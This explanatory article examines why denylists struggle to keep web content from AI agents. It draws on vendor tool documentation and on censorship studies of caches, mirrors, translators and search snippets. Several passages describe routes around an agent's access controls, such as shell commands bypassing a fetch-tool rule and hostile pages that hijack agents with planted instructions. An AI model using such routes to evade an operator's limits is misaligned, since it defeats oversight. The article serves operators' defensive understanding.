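# Why denylists struggle to control what information an AI agent can reach

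## What does a denylist block, and what is it meant to keep from an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as web search, page fetching and code execution and reading each result before choosing its next step. An agent with web access can try to open any public page, and its operator (the person or company that sets it up) may want to keep it away from some pages. One of the simplest ways to do that is a denylist, a list of destinations the agent may not contact. Everything not on the list stays open. An entry can name a domain such as example.com, the full web address of a single page, or an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the network. An allowlist instead names the only destinations the agent may contact, and the system refuses the rest. Older writing calls the two a blacklist and a whitelist, and many vendors call a denylist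 a "blocklist".

Such lists are much older than AI agents. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering*, written by Barnes, Cooper and colleagues (2016) for the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, describes companies that block websites unsuited to work and countries that require internet providers to block illegal material. In their account, a list's purpose usually determines its type. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach and affect, usually needs an allowlist, because the program inside has few legitimate reasons to connect anywhere. Someone who objects to only a few items on an otherwise useful network tends to choose a denylist. An agent doing open-ended research looks more like the second case, since its operator can't say in advance which pages it will need.

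### The path of one request

Suppose an agent decides to read the page at example.com/reports/2026. The model has no network connection of its own, so it writes a request for the surrounding software to carry out. That software, or the network beyond it, can compare the request with a denylist at several points on the way to the website, but less information is available for the comparison at later points.

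The full address is available at the tool, but not every tool uses all of it. The search and fetch tools that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells to programmers both accept a setting called `blocked_domains`. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry for a domain also covers its subdomains, so blocking example.com also blocks docs.example.com. For search, an entry may include a path, so an operator can block example.com/blog and leave the rest of the site open. The fetch tool compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches anything. An operator who copied this entry from the search list into the fetch tool's list would leave the blog open to fetching. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, when the fetch tool finds a match, it returns the error code `url_not_allowed` instead of the page.

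OpenAI's search tool limits a denylist to 100 domains. Anthropic's *Web search tool* gives no maximum but warns that a long domain list can make a search request too large to run.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a denylist that the operator doesn't write. Before its WebFetch tool opens a page, the tool sends the hostname (the example.com part of the address) to Anthropic, which checks it against what Anthropic's *Data usage* page calls "a safety blocklist maintained by Anthropic". The tool doesn't send the path or the page's contents. It keeps each answer for five minutes, and a user can turn the check off. Because Anthropic receives only the hostname, it can't use this list to block one bad page without blocking the whole site.

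According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), WebFetch first limits the length of the address, switches to an encrypted connection and strips out any login details. It then runs the hostname check before fetching the page. If the website redirects to a different host, WebFetch returns the new address to the agent instead of following the redirect. The agent then has to make a new call, which triggers another hostname check. Without that rule, a permitted site could redirect the agent to one on the denylist.

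Once the tool has approved the request, the computer looks up the IP address for example.com in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. A filter at this point can check only the name, and it blocks the request by withholding the address.

The computer then opens a connection, which a filter on the network can check. If the connection uses HTTPS, the full web address is encrypted. Barnes and colleagues explain that the filter must then either judge by IP address and port or decrypt the traffic by posing as the website, which works only if the agent's computer trusts the filter's certificate. Unrelated websites can share an IP address, so blocking it to stop one site also stops the others. Stopping what a filter was meant to let through is called overblocking, and the opposite error, letting through what it was meant to stop, is called underblocking.

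Sandboxes for agents often send all traffic through an intermediary called a proxy. In the sandbox that Anthropic provides for shell commands in Claude Code, a command can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which compares the requested hostname with lists of allowed and denied domains. If the hostname passes, the proxy looks up its IP addresses and refuses the connection if all of them are local, such as the address of the user's own machine. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't distinguish between pages on the same site. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, uses a similar design in its agent sandboxes. Its rules match a hostname, an IP address or a range of addresses, and for HTTP traffic they can also match the path.

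The website comes last. It can refuse to answer, whatever the operator's list permits.

A check at any of these points applies only to the traffic that passes through it, and an agent usually has more than one way to reach the internet. According to Anthropic's *Tools* page, Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents, turns on a shell, web fetch and web search by default. In Claude Code, the sandbox's list of domains does not limit WebFetch, and a rule on WebFetch does not limit the shell. Anthropic warns users that, despite such a rule, an agent allowed to run shell commands can still use them "to reach any URL". An operator who wants to keep an agent off one site may therefore need to block it in three places, each with its own matching rules.

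### When the text comes from somewhere else

A denylist blocks requests to a website, but an agent often gets the site's content without sending it a request. A search tool returns snippets, which are short extracts of pages, and a snippet may already contain the sentence the agent was looking for. A tool may also return a cached copy of a page, kept by a search engine, archive or other service.

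AWS's *Web Search*, a tool from Amazon's cloud computing business, currently works entirely from stored content. Its search operation returns titles, addresses and snippets from an index that Amazon built. Its fetch operation returns the stored text of a page from "a snapshot of web content hosted inside AWS". If the agent asks for example.com/reports/2026 and Amazon has a copy, the text arrives without a name lookup for example.com or a connection to it. A filter on the operator's network could examine only the connection to Amazon. OpenAI has an optional setting that limits its search tool to cached and indexed results. Anthropic's fetch tool also keeps copies, and Anthropic cautions that the text it returns may not be the latest version.

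Unlike a denylist checked at the network edge, one checked inside a search tool can drop every result from example.com, cached or not, because each result still carries the address it came from.

Even the better-placed list misses two other kinds of copy, because they come from a different address from the one it blocks. A mirror is a copy of a page or dataset published elsewhere. A relay is a service, such as a web translator, that fetches a page and passes on the content under its own address. The next section covers censorship researchers' measurements of how often such routes stay open.

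### What operators want from the list

Barnes and colleagues give three broad motives for blocking on ordinary networks: security, objections to certain content, and business arrangements such as paid access. The motives for restricting an agent overlap with these but fall into different categories, and whether a denylist can work depends on those differences.

One purpose is to keep the agent off malicious pages. Web browsers such as Chrome and Firefox have long done this for people by checking an address with Google's Safe Browsing service before loading it. For an agent, a malicious page can also contain text written to hijack it, since a model can mistake instructions in a document for instructions from its user. Claude Code's list seems to serve this purpose at least in part. Anthropic calls it a safety list, and *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* guesses that it covers "obviously malicious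 domains" and perhaps sites with copyright restrictions.

Another is to respect a website's refusal. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt, which states which automated visitors may fetch which pages. It would be natural to suppose that a developer's denylist simply collects these refusals. Saxton (2026), in *The limits of Claude's web access*, tested that over two days in September 2026, by reading the robots.txt files of 35 sites and asking Claude Code to open pages. Eleven of the 35 files blocked Claude-User, the bot that fetches pages when a person asks for them. But the refusals and Anthropic's list did not line up:

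| Site | Rule in the site's robots.txt | Result of Anthropic's check |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | Blocks the bot that collects training data, but not Claude-User | Refused |
| CNN | Blocks Claude-User | Passed |
| Amazon UK | Blocks Claude-User | Passed |

CNN's server then refused Claude's request but returned a normal page to an ordinary one. The fetch from Amazon went ahead despite the file, but it returned code with no product text. Saxton picked the sites by hand and calls the tests small and informal, so the counts are little evidence about the web at large. Three mismatches still show that the list is not a copy of the sites' wishes. Anthropic does not publish its criteria, so it is hard to establish what the list is based on.

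Evaluators block sites for a different reason. When they test an agent with web access on hard research questions, they want the score to reflect how well it does the research. If a website has published the questions with their answers, the agent can look the answers up, so the obvious response is to block that website.

The highest-stakes use of a denylist is to keep hazardous knowledge from an agent, such as methods for making a pathogen more dangerous or for breaking into a particular computer system. An operator might want an agent to read many biology papers without coming across a few specific procedures.

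Vendors also use denylists to limit where an agent can send data. Claude Science, an Anthropic product for researchers, runs its analysis code in a sandbox with an allowlist that users can extend. Anthropic also keeps a denylist of anonymous upload and paste sites, chat services that accept posts without an account, and similar destinations. Neither users nor administrators can remove an entry. A denylist suits the narrow job of stopping users from adding these known routes for sending data out to the allowlist.

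### Contact with a place and possession of a fact

A denylist stops an agent from connecting to the sites on the list. For some purposes, that is enough. A malicious page can't hijack an agent that never loads it, even if the agent later learns the same facts from a newspaper. An agent also can't upload a file to a site it can't connect to. In these cases, every blocked connection helps, even if the list is incomplete.

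The evaluator and the operator worried about pathogens instead want to keep the agent from learning a fact, which isn't tied to a single address. The fact may appear on one page or ten thousand, in different words and languages. Barnes and colleagues point out that when a domain is blocked, its owner can move the content to another. For these operators, refusing a connection helps only if the agent doesn't get the fact by another route.

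A publisher may refuse automated access to its website because it wants fewer automated visits, or because it objects to AI products giving away its reporting. In the second case, it cares about where the reporting ends up and may not much mind who collected it.

A denylist can improve an agent's sources without keeping information from it, as an example in OpenAI's documentation for its search tool shows. The sample request asks how doctors use the drug semaglutide to treat diabetes. It blocks reddit.com, quora.com and wikipedia.org, and lists sites the search may use, including that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The developer probably wants better sources, and gets them if the filter works perfectly. Even with Wikipedia blocked, the agent can still report that doctors prescribe semaglutide for type 2 diabetes, because the FDA publishes that too.

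Now suppose an examiner had written the same three entries to stop an agent from looking up the answer to a test question about what semaglutide treats. The filter would work the same way and its log would show no contact with Wikipedia, but the agent would still have the answer. It might have had the answer even without web access, since the fact probably appears many times in the training data of a model trained on a large share of the public web. The log records only connections, so the examiner would have to ask the agent the question to find out whether it knows the fact.

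## How does a blocked page stay readable, and what have censorship studies measured?

Governments maintain some of the largest denylists in use, and researchers have tested them for more than twenty years. China's national filter, often called the Great Firewall, works partly as a denylist. GFWatch, a project that monitors blocking in China, found more than 640,000 blocked domains between March 2020 and early 2024 (Dirks, 2024). If people behind such a filter can still read text from a blocked page, an agent behind a similar filter could too.

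Censors rarely publish their lists, so researchers usually request many pages from inside a country and compare the results with those of the same requests made elsewhere. Zittrain and Edelman, in *Empirical Analysis of Internet Filtering in China*, tested 204,012 websites this way in 2002. They counted a site as blocked only if it failed to load from at least two places in China on at least two days but loaded normally in the United States. By that standard, China blocked 18,931 sites. More than 50,000 had failed at least once, which shows how easily a network fault can be mistaken for censorship.

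*Censorship in the Wild* (Chaabane, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2014) analysed leaked logs, released by activists, from seven filtering machines in Syria. The logs cover about 751 million requests over nine days in July and August 2011, and they show both what people requested and what the filters did.

Both methods test whether a page arrived, so the studies can show that a filter failed to keep text out, but they don't measure whether the reader learned what the text said.

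Some pages stay readable because nobody listed them. Zittrain and Edelman tested the same set of sexually explicit pages in two countries. Saudi Arabia blocked 685 of 795, or 86%, while China blocked 101 of the 752 that were still online, or 13%. A longer list would fix this underblocking, but caches, mirrors, relays and search snippets can deliver the text of a page that the censor has already listed.

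### Caches and archives

For many years, Google's search results included links to its cached copies of pages. Opening a cached copy sent the request to Google, so a filter that only checked destinations against a denylist, and allowed Google, would let the reader see a blocked page's text as it was when Google copied it.

*Google Search & Cache Filtering Behind China's Great Firewall* (2004) reports how China blocked Google's cached copies of web pages. The OpenNet Initiative, a partnership of research groups at Toronto, Harvard and Cambridge, connected to 37 Google servers from 11 computers on four Chinese backbone networks, and all 37 answered. When the researchers asked the same servers for a cached page, the connection broke. The firewall was reading each request and cutting the connection if it found a piece of text that Google used in the addresses of its cached pages, rather than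 blocking the cache as a destination. To confirm this, the researchers sent the same text in a request to a server unrelated to Google, and the firewall cut that connection too.

The rule stopped only Google's copies. Yahoo and a smaller search engine, Gigablast, also offered cached pages, and the firewall had no similar rule for either. A separate filter blocked requests whose address contained a banned word, such as part of the name of the Falun Gong spiritual movement. It could still stop some requests for Yahoo's copies, because those requests included the original page's address. Gigablast's requests did not include it, so the filter had nothing to match.

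| Search engine | Cached copy of a blocked page | Cached copy when the original address contained a banned word |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Connection cut | Connection cut |
| Yahoo | Delivered | Connection cut |
| Gigablast | Delivered | Delivered |

The OpenNet Initiative concluded that China had deliberately targeted Google, and added that even the Google rule was easy to defeat. China had left two equivalent services open, although it understood the general problem well enough to write a rule for one.

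The Chinese method also depended on reading the request, which was possible in 2004 because most web traffic was unencrypted. Now that HTTPS is widespread, the firewall can usually only block an entire site or leave all of it open, as Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) explains. Citizen Lab is a University of Toronto group that studies internet censorship.

*BESS vs The Google Search Engine (Cache, Groups, Images)* (Finkelstein, 2001) found that BESS, a filter that the company N2H2 sold to schools and libraries, banned Google's cached pages everywhere. The ban stopped people from reading blocked pages through the cache, but it also blocked every harmless page there. BESS let through pornography in Google Groups, an archive of online discussions, and classed all Google image searching as pornographic. All three services held a huge mixture of material under Google's addresses, and BESS did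 not separate the acceptable material from the rest in any of them.

Syria's censor had done little to stop people from reading blocked pages through Google's cache. Among the 751 million requests in the Syrian logs, Chaabane and colleagues found 4,860 for cached pages. The filters refused 13 of them. Twelve contained a banned keyword, and the other was for a copy of a Facebook page about the Syrian revolution. The remaining 4,847 went through, including requests for copies of pages from an opposition website and the newspaper site aawsat.com, which Syria blocked at their original addresses.

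Most of the 4,860 requests were probably for pages that Syria didn't block, so the share that got through, more than 99%, isn't a success rate for reaching blocked material. Chaabane and colleagues describe the number that reached censored content as small and don't give a count. They call the cache "very effective" for this purpose, and the evidence supports something close to that, since the filters could have stopped these requests and almost never did. The filters could read whole addresses on unencrypted connections, but they had no rule connecting an entry for aawsat.com with Google's copy of the site.

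Few people used the route. About six in every million requests were cache requests, but this figure makes them seem rarer than they were, because one visit to an ordinary web page generates many requests.

The broadest test, *The Anatomy of Web Censorship in Pakistan* (Nabi, 2013), began with 597 addresses that the telecommunications regulator had sent to internet providers in 2010. Nabi removed duplicates and dead sites and replaced a series of YouTube videos with one entry for YouTube, which the government had since blocked entirely. That left 307 sites. Google's cache had a readable copy of all of them, and Bing and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, gave similar results.

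Pakistan was no longer blocking all 307, however. In tests from several networks before April 2013, 192 were blocked and the other 115 opened normally. After the country moved to a new, centralized filter that spring, 184 were blocked. The cache covered all 307, so it covered the 192. Nabi's check was also a poor measure of how useful each copy was. A stored copy of YouTube's front page would count as a success, even though the government objected to the videos. A stored copy of a page of text is much closer to the original.

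Google has since closed its cache to the public. Southern, a reporter at the trade publication Search Engine Journal, writes that preserving old versions of pages now falls more heavily on groups such as the Internet Archive. A person behind a filter today has fewer places to find a stored copy than Nabi had in 2013. The change matters less for an agent, because some AI search tools, such as AWS's, supply stored copies themselves.

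### Mirrors and republished copies

The filter finds no match for a mirror's address, so the reader receives the full text. Unlike a cached copy, a mirror may also be current if its owner keeps updating it.

*Government mandated blocking of foreign Web content*, an early paper on state blocking orders, identifies two limits on mirroring. Mirrors suit static pages, because copying a forum or a database-driven site takes great effort. Readers also have to find out where the mirror is. The paper reports that in 1997 the Dutch internet provider XS4ALL changed its IP addresses every hour to escape a block.

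A page can have more than one address even on its own site. Syria allowed most of Facebook but put certain political pages on its denylist, including one called Syrian.Revolution. The filters refused 1,461 requests for that page and allowed 891. According to Chaabane and colleagues, the denylist entries matched only a narrow range of the forms the page's address could take. Blocking all of facebook.com would have stopped every request for the page, but the Syrian authorities had decided months earlier to let people use Facebook.

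People often republish documents without trying to defeat a filter. Zittrain and Edelman found that China blocked uscourts.gov, the website of the United States federal courts, and all its subdomains. They thought China might want to keep out information about American courts and their rulings. But FindLaw, LexisNexis and Westlaw, three services that publish American legal material, remained accessible. A list can therefore block a document's official source but omit its main republishers, and an operator who lists one website because of a particular document can easily make this omission. LexisNexis and Westlaw charge for access, and Zittrain and Edelman didn't compare the services' contents with the courts' site, so we don't know how much a Chinese reader could recover.

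The Syrian logs record copying on a larger scale through BitTorrent, a system in which users download files from one another instead of from a central website. Chaabane and colleagues counted 338,168 BitTorrent requests from 38,575 users for 35,331 different items, and the filters allowed 99.97% of the requests. A BitTorrent request usually identifies a file by a long code calculated from its contents, so a keyword filter has no title to check. The researchers were able to look up the titles of 77% of the files, and they found that the filters had allowed requests for some files whose titles contained Syria's banned keywords.

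Syria's denylist blocked the official download pages for chat programs such as Skype, but some of these users downloaded the programs from each other. The researchers found no files that they could tie directly to sensitive topics such as the Syrian revolution, although people may have shared such files without announcing them publicly. The 99.97% figure is therefore weaker evidence that BitTorrent supplied forbidden political information than it might seem.

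None of these studies counted the mirrors of a set of blocked pages, but measurements of duplication across the web give a rough idea of how many there might be. In one of the first, *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (1997), Broder and colleagues split each of 30 million pages into short overlapping runs of words and compared the pages by the share of runs they had in common. About 12 million pages belonged to groups whose members were at least roughly half the same. In *On the Evolution of Clusters of Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (2003), Fetterly, Manasse and Najork applied a stricter standard to 150 million pages. They found that more than a quarter closely resembled another page in the collection, and that most such pairs were still near-duplicates ten weeks later.

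Newer figures come from text collected to train language models. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee and colleagues found that about 3% of the documents in C4, a large collection of web text, were near-duplicates, as were about 14% of those in a collection of news articles. One 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, even though C4's makers had already removed many repeated passages.

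These percentages don't translate directly into a failure rate for denylists. Many duplicates are on the same website as the original, so blocking the domain would block both. But all the methods match strings of words, so they miss articles that report the same fact in different sentences. This is clearest in news, where 14% of articles may be near-copies, but presumably a much larger share of events are covered by more than one article.

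### Translators and other relays

A web translator can act as a relay because it connects to the blocked site from outside the filter. If the user's connection to the translator is encrypted, the filter can identify only the translator. The user gets the current page in another language, and a rough translation is often enough to convey a fact. According to *Government mandated blocking of foreign Web content*, some of these services fail on pages that change with each visit or require a login.

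Saudi Arabia recognized this gap early and closed it by adding the relays to its list. The main test, reported in *Documentation of Internet Filtering in Saudi Arabia*, is from May 2002, when the government's Internet Services Unit let Zittrain and Edelman send requests through the country's central filter for two weeks. They requested 64,557 pages and found 2,038 blocked. Further tests showed that the filter also blocked web page translators, well-known proxy servers and privacy services. Zittrain and Edelman called these "loophole" sites because each could fetch other pages on a user's behalf.

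Zittrain and Edelman judged that the Saudi filter was "likely relatively effective" at limiting what most people in the country read. This supports the use of denylists, because an ordinary user may not find a way through if the list includes the best-known relays and its keepers add new ones as they find them. But they expected skilled users to devise new methods. Their judgment also relied partly on deterrence, since staff could review the records of permitted requests and users risked an investigation. They tested only ordinary web requests and had no data on what Saudi users did.

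Chaabane and colleagues measured how such a list performs in practice, using a 4% sample of Syria's traffic logs. They identified 821 domains that a commercial classification service labelled as anonymizers, a category that includes relay websites. Syria's filters never refused a request to 92.7% of these domains, but those domains received only a quarter of the roughly 122,000 requests to anonymizers. The other three-quarters went to the remaining 60 or so domains, where the filters refused at least some requests. The censor had concentrated on the services people used most and missed many obscure ones.

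Even among the 60, the filtering was inconsistent. For more than half of them, Syria allowed more requests than it refused. Chaabane and colleagues think the filters were probably reacting to keywords in particular requests, not to the services' names.

In Pakistan, Nabi tried CoralCDN, a peer-to-peer network that delivered websites faster by spreading copies across many computers. Like a translator, it returned other sites' pages under its own address. Nabi could reach all 307 sites on the test list through it. Like Google's cache, CoralCDN had a purpose unrelated to censorship, and the regulator had apparently not thought to list it.

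In October 2022 Google ended its translation service in mainland China, which removed one large relay for blocked pages there. According to GigaLaw's *Google Stops Offering Its Translation Services in Mainland China* (2022), visitors instead found a generic search bar and a link to Google's Hong Kong page, which the mainland blocks.

The translation services that remain available in China censor text themselves. A 2024 study, summarized by Lantern, which collects research on internet censorship, found 11,634 censorship rules across five services: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Youdao and Microsoft's Bing. When a text triggered a rule, the service left out some or all of the translation, and only Alibaba displayed any notice. On Tencent, a single mention of Xi Jinping in any of 15 forms, including nicknames and spellings in the Latin alphabet, suppressed the whole translation, not just the sentence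 that contained it.

A translator with such rules examines the words themselves, so unlike a list of addresses, it can withhold the same passage whichever website it came from. But it can only catch words that somebody thought to include. Tencent, for example, needed separate rules for different forms of one man's name. It also enforced between 4% and 5% of its known rules inconsistently. Baidu and Tencent applied their rules to both the submitted text and the translation, while Alibaba and Bing checked only the submitted text. Most of the rules are in Chinese, so Alibaba and Bing censored less when the original was in another language.

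The tests used text submitted for translation, not whole websites, so they show more about how these services treat sensitive words than about how well they work as relays. Unlike an error page, a censored translation can also mislead the user. OTTIAQ, Quebec's professional order of translators, attributes the study to Citizen Lab and points out that a user who believes a censored translation is accurate may be left with a lasting misunderstanding.

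### Search snippets

A search snippet is the smallest copy of a blocked page. A filter that blocks the page can stop an agent from opening the result, but the agent has already received the snippet.

According to a press report quoted in Joi Ito's blog post *Does Google help governments censor results?* (2004), people in China who searched Google for "falun gong" or "human rights in china" received an ordinary-looking page of results. If they clicked on a result, their browser went to a blank or government-approved page, or they lost access to Google for an hour or two.

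The OpenNet Initiative's bulletin, four months later, reports instead that when a search contained certain banned words, the firewall cut the connection to Google and the user received no results. Both accounts could be correct. Zhu, Bronk and Wallach (2011), in *An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering*, repeated searches over a long period and found that the firewall's keyword blocking varied over time. But the bulletin is based on systematic tests, while the press report doesn't give the number of searches its description covers. The snippet route was open in China at some times and for some searches, and nobody appears to have measured how often.

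Blocking a search because of its keywords removes acceptable results along with the objectionable ones. A search engine's operator can be more selective. *Probing Chinese search engine filtering* (nart, 2004) reported that Baidu and Yisou were already filtering by keyword in 2004. Google followed in January 2006 with Google.cn, a Chinese service that censored its own results.

In the most detailed study of how this works, Citizen Lab tested eight platforms in 2022 and 2023, including the search engines Baidu, Sogou and the Chinese version of Bing, and found more than 60,000 censorship rules. Under what it calls hard censorship, a search that contains a banned combination of words returns nothing. Under soft censorship, the search returns results only from a set of authorized websites, and the user sees a normal page with no sign that anything is missing.

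In the first experiment, the researchers searched for the names of 18,863 people with Wikipedia articles. At least one platform censored each of 1,054 names. Bing censored 189, all of them softly.

They then examined which websites the soft rules let through. For 83 names that all three search engines censored softly, they collected every domain in the first 100 results, 326 in total. For each name and engine, they searched each domain separately to see whether it could return any results. Bing used the same list of 92 allowed domains for every name. Baidu had roughly two lists, of 70 and 301 domains, and Sogou's lists ranged from 13 to 67. Most of the allowed domains were state-approved news sites, and many of the others belonged to the government or the Communist Party.

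The share of the web that remained available for a sensitive search on Bing was far smaller than 92 out of 326, or just over a quarter. The 326 domains came from results that the engines had already censored, so nearly all of them were on at least one engine's approved list. The test missed websites that no engine would show for these names.

When a search contains a word on their list of sensitive words, these companies switch to what amounts to an allowlist of websites instead of a denylist. Cached pages, mirrors and snippets from unapproved addresses then can't appear in the results. An approved news site could still report the sensitive fact, but the Chinese state has some control over what those sites publish. An agent's operator usually has no such control over the sites it permits.

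The method also suppresses a lot that nobody meant to censor. Bing had a single soft rule containing the character for Xi, and it covered every search that included the character. Bing therefore restricted searches for the actress Xi Xue, who shares Xi Jinping's surname. Baidu had 559 soft rules containing the character, aimed at particular nicknames and phrases. On Weibo, a social network, a rule against the drug GHB also matched the name of the Hong Kong musician DoughBoy, which contains the letters "ghB".

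The lists of words also need constant updating. From January 2023, Citizen Lab tested the platforms with text from newly published news articles, and by 2 April it had found thousands more rules, including 4,438 on Sogou. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a rule was new or had escaped their earlier tests, but some had to be recent. Weibo had a rule for "Chinese spy balloon", a phrase that became sensitive after the United States shot one down on 4 February. Baidu had a rule that combined Xi's and Vladimir Putin's names with the words "arrest warrant", weeks after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin.

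## Why not block the copies as well?

An operator who knows that a page survives in copies can add the copies to the denylist. Saudi Arabia put web translators on its list, and Syria could have added Google's cache. Whether this keeps a fact from an agent depends on how complete the list has to be and how much harmless material each new entry blocks.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose a fact appears in k places on the web, and a denylist covers each place independently with probability c. The chance that it covers all of them is then cᵏ.

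With 20 copies and a 95% chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A list that blocks 19 copies out of 20 on average will leave at least one open almost two times in three. An operator who wants to be 99% sure of blocking all 20 needs about a 99.95% chance of blocking each, which means missing one copy in 2,000.

| Number of copies | All blocked if c = 95% | All blocked if c = 99% | All blocked if c = 99.9% |
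|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

Real copies are not independent, so the formula's estimate of the chance of covering them all can be too low or too high. It is too low when copies tend to be blocked or missed together. One entry for an archive blocks every copy stored there, and someone who searches for a distinctive sentence will probably find most of the word-for-word copies at once. If the list always covered either all 20 copies or none, the chance of covering them all would be 95%, not 36%.

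The formula overestimates the chance of blocking every copy when some copies are much harder to find than others. A list that includes 95% of the copies on average could always include the same 19 of 20 copies and never include the last, perhaps a summary in another language. The chance of blocking all 20 is then zero. A limit on the list's length can also reduce the chance, because adding one entry may require removing another.

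With 20 copies and an average coverage of 95%, the chance that the denylist blocks every copy could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. An operator who wants to be 99% confident of blocking them all needs an average coverage of at least 99%, however the copies depend on one another, and 99.95% in the worst case.

Nobody appears to have measured c for the copies of a document, but researchers face a comparable search problem when they look for domains that China blocks. *Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists* (2024) reports finding 1,490 potentially blocked domains by crawling about 72,000 web addresses. An earlier crawl of a million addresses found 1,255, and only 17 domains appeared in both results. If the results were random samples from one fixed set, that overlap would imply a set of about 110,000 domains, of which each search found little more than 1%. This is a loose estimate, because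 the samples weren't random and China's list changes over time. An operator looking for copies of a known text also has an easier job, because they can search for its wording.

### Keeping the list current

China's blocklist gives an idea of the upkeep. *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (Hoang, Niaki and colleagues, 2021) describes the first nine months of results from GFWatch. When someone looks up a blocked domain, the firewall replies with a false IP address, even when the lookup comes from abroad. The researchers sent lookups from the United States to two machines in China that don't answer such requests, so any reply had to come from the firewall. They then repeated the test from inside China.

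Between April and December 2020, they tested 534 million domains and found 311,000 blocked. By adding random characters to the blocked names, they worked out that about 138,700 underlying entries accounted for all of them. Most of these entries were little-known sites, with only 1.3% among the 100,000 most popular domains and about 87% absent from a ranking of some 7 million.

The firewall blocked most of these domains soon after they entered the tests, but some took months. Two sites about COVID-19, ccpcoronavirus.com and covidhaber.net, entered in April, and the firewall began blocking them in July and September. Hoang and colleagues infer from the uneven delays that both automated tools and people maintain the list. A newly registered site may publish nothing for a while, so the censor may have reacted to the content faster than these dates suggest. By the end of December, about 9% of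 the entries the researchers had found were no longer in force.

Delays of this length matter even if the operator eventually finds every copy. If one new copy appears each month on average and each takes two months to block, an average of two copies will be open at any time. If the copies appear at random times, at least one will be open about 86% of the time.

### What else each entry blocks

An operator could make up for an incomplete list by blocking more broadly, for example by refusing every archive, translation service and code host. But this would also block the many other things those services carry. Blocking content delivery networks would have the same problem, because they serve many customers' websites from shared machines.

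The problem is most severe for filters that block by IP address. *Web Sites Sharing IP Addresses* (Edelman, 2003) covered 20.1 million working .com, .net and .org websites. Of these, 87.3% shared an IP address with at least one other site in the collection, and 69.8% were on servers with 50 or more sites. These percentages overstate the harm from blocking an address, because many of the sites were empty. The busiest address served 970,412 domains, all showing the same "under construction" page.

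Other addresses held real and unrelated content. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, lists an example in *Attachment 2*, an exhibit drawn from Edelman's data. The website of a city alderman in Annapolis shared an address with a site of dirty jokes and at least 344 other domains. Edelman adds that the people who choose what to block usually can't foresee such damage, because the domain name system offers no easy way to list the sites on a server. Russia ran into the same problem when it tried to shut down the messaging app Telegram by blocking IP addresses. The attempt stopped people's water boilers from working, according to Mediazona's *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026).

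A filter that matches names avoids the problem of shared addresses, but it can block unrelated sites whose names happen to contain a blocked name. GFWatch found 311,000 blocked domains, and Hoang and colleagues classed 41,000 of them, or about 13%, as sites of this kind. China's entry for torproject.org, the site of an anonymity tool, also blocked mentorproject.org. Three entries, for 919.com, jetos.com and 33a.com, accounted for 15,000 of the 41,000.

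Better matching rules would prevent this kind of overblocking, and China later corrected the torproject.org entry. But the 13% excludes harmless pages on domains that the censor meant to block, and better matching wouldn't unblock those. For instance, the firewall blocks every address under cs.colorado.edu, including a University of Colorado system for course materials. Students in China lost access to it during the pandemic, when many were studying remotely.

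Blocking single pages would do less damage, but it can still disrupt the rest of a site. Britain tried it in December 2008, when web traffic was mostly unencrypted. The Internet Watch Foundation, which compiles a list of child abuse images for internet providers to block, added Wikipedia's article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 Scorpions album whose cover showed a naked child, and the page describing the image. Readers lost the article's text, but the image file stayed accessible. To apply the block, large providers sent their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few proxies. Wikipedia could no longer tell these customers apart, so its controls against vandalism stopped many of them from editing. The foundation withdrew the entry after four days, citing the image's age and wide availability.

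In June 2015 Wikipedia encrypted its whole site. After that, a network filter could not block a single article, but it could still block a whole language edition, because each edition has its own subdomain. In *Analyzing accessibility of Wikipedia projects around the world*, Clark, Faris and Heacock Jones (2017) studied how governments responded, using Wikipedia's records of requests for 1.7 million articles between November 2011 and April 2016 and evidence of what people in 15 countries could open. According to Silicon UK's summary, governments overall censored Wikipedia less in June 2016 than before the change.

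The obvious explanation is that some censors would rather leave an objectionable article open than block a whole encyclopedia, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Some governments also later chose the wider block. *Wikipedia's Fight Against Censorship* (Ukani, 2017) reports that after the study ended, China blocked Wikipedia in more languages and Turkey blocked it in all of them. Turkey objected to passages in the English edition that described the country as a sponsor of terrorist groups, but it kept every edition blocked from April 2017 until January 2020.

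An agent's operator has more options than these governments. A filter inside the agent's tools could block one page of an archive and leave the rest open, as long as it compares whole addresses. An operator also doesn't have to keep the web usable for a whole country. An agent that summarizes medical trials might lose little if its operator blocked every translator and archive. Blocking code hosts would hurt a programming agent much more, because it needs them for most of its work.

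### States that list what they permit

A government that switches to an allowlist no longer has to search for copies. dekoder's *Whitelist (Internetzensur)* (2026) dates Russia's shift toward allowlists to about 2024.

The main example is Russia's mobile internet. Carnegie Politika (2025) counted an average of 2,000 mobile shutdowns a month in a campaign that began in May 2025. That autumn, the authorities introduced a list of sites that would keep working during a shutdown. According to CNews' *Вместо миллиарда сайтов доступны несколько десятков* (2026), more than 60% of mobile sessions nationwide ran under restrictions in the first half of 2026. Aris (2026), in *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent*, gives regional figures for July from the network-monitoring company Vigo:

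| Area | Mobile sessions without restrictions, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod, on the Ukrainian border | About 12% |
| Central Federal District as a whole | 30.5% |
| St Petersburg | 43.9% |
| Moscow and its region | About 49% |

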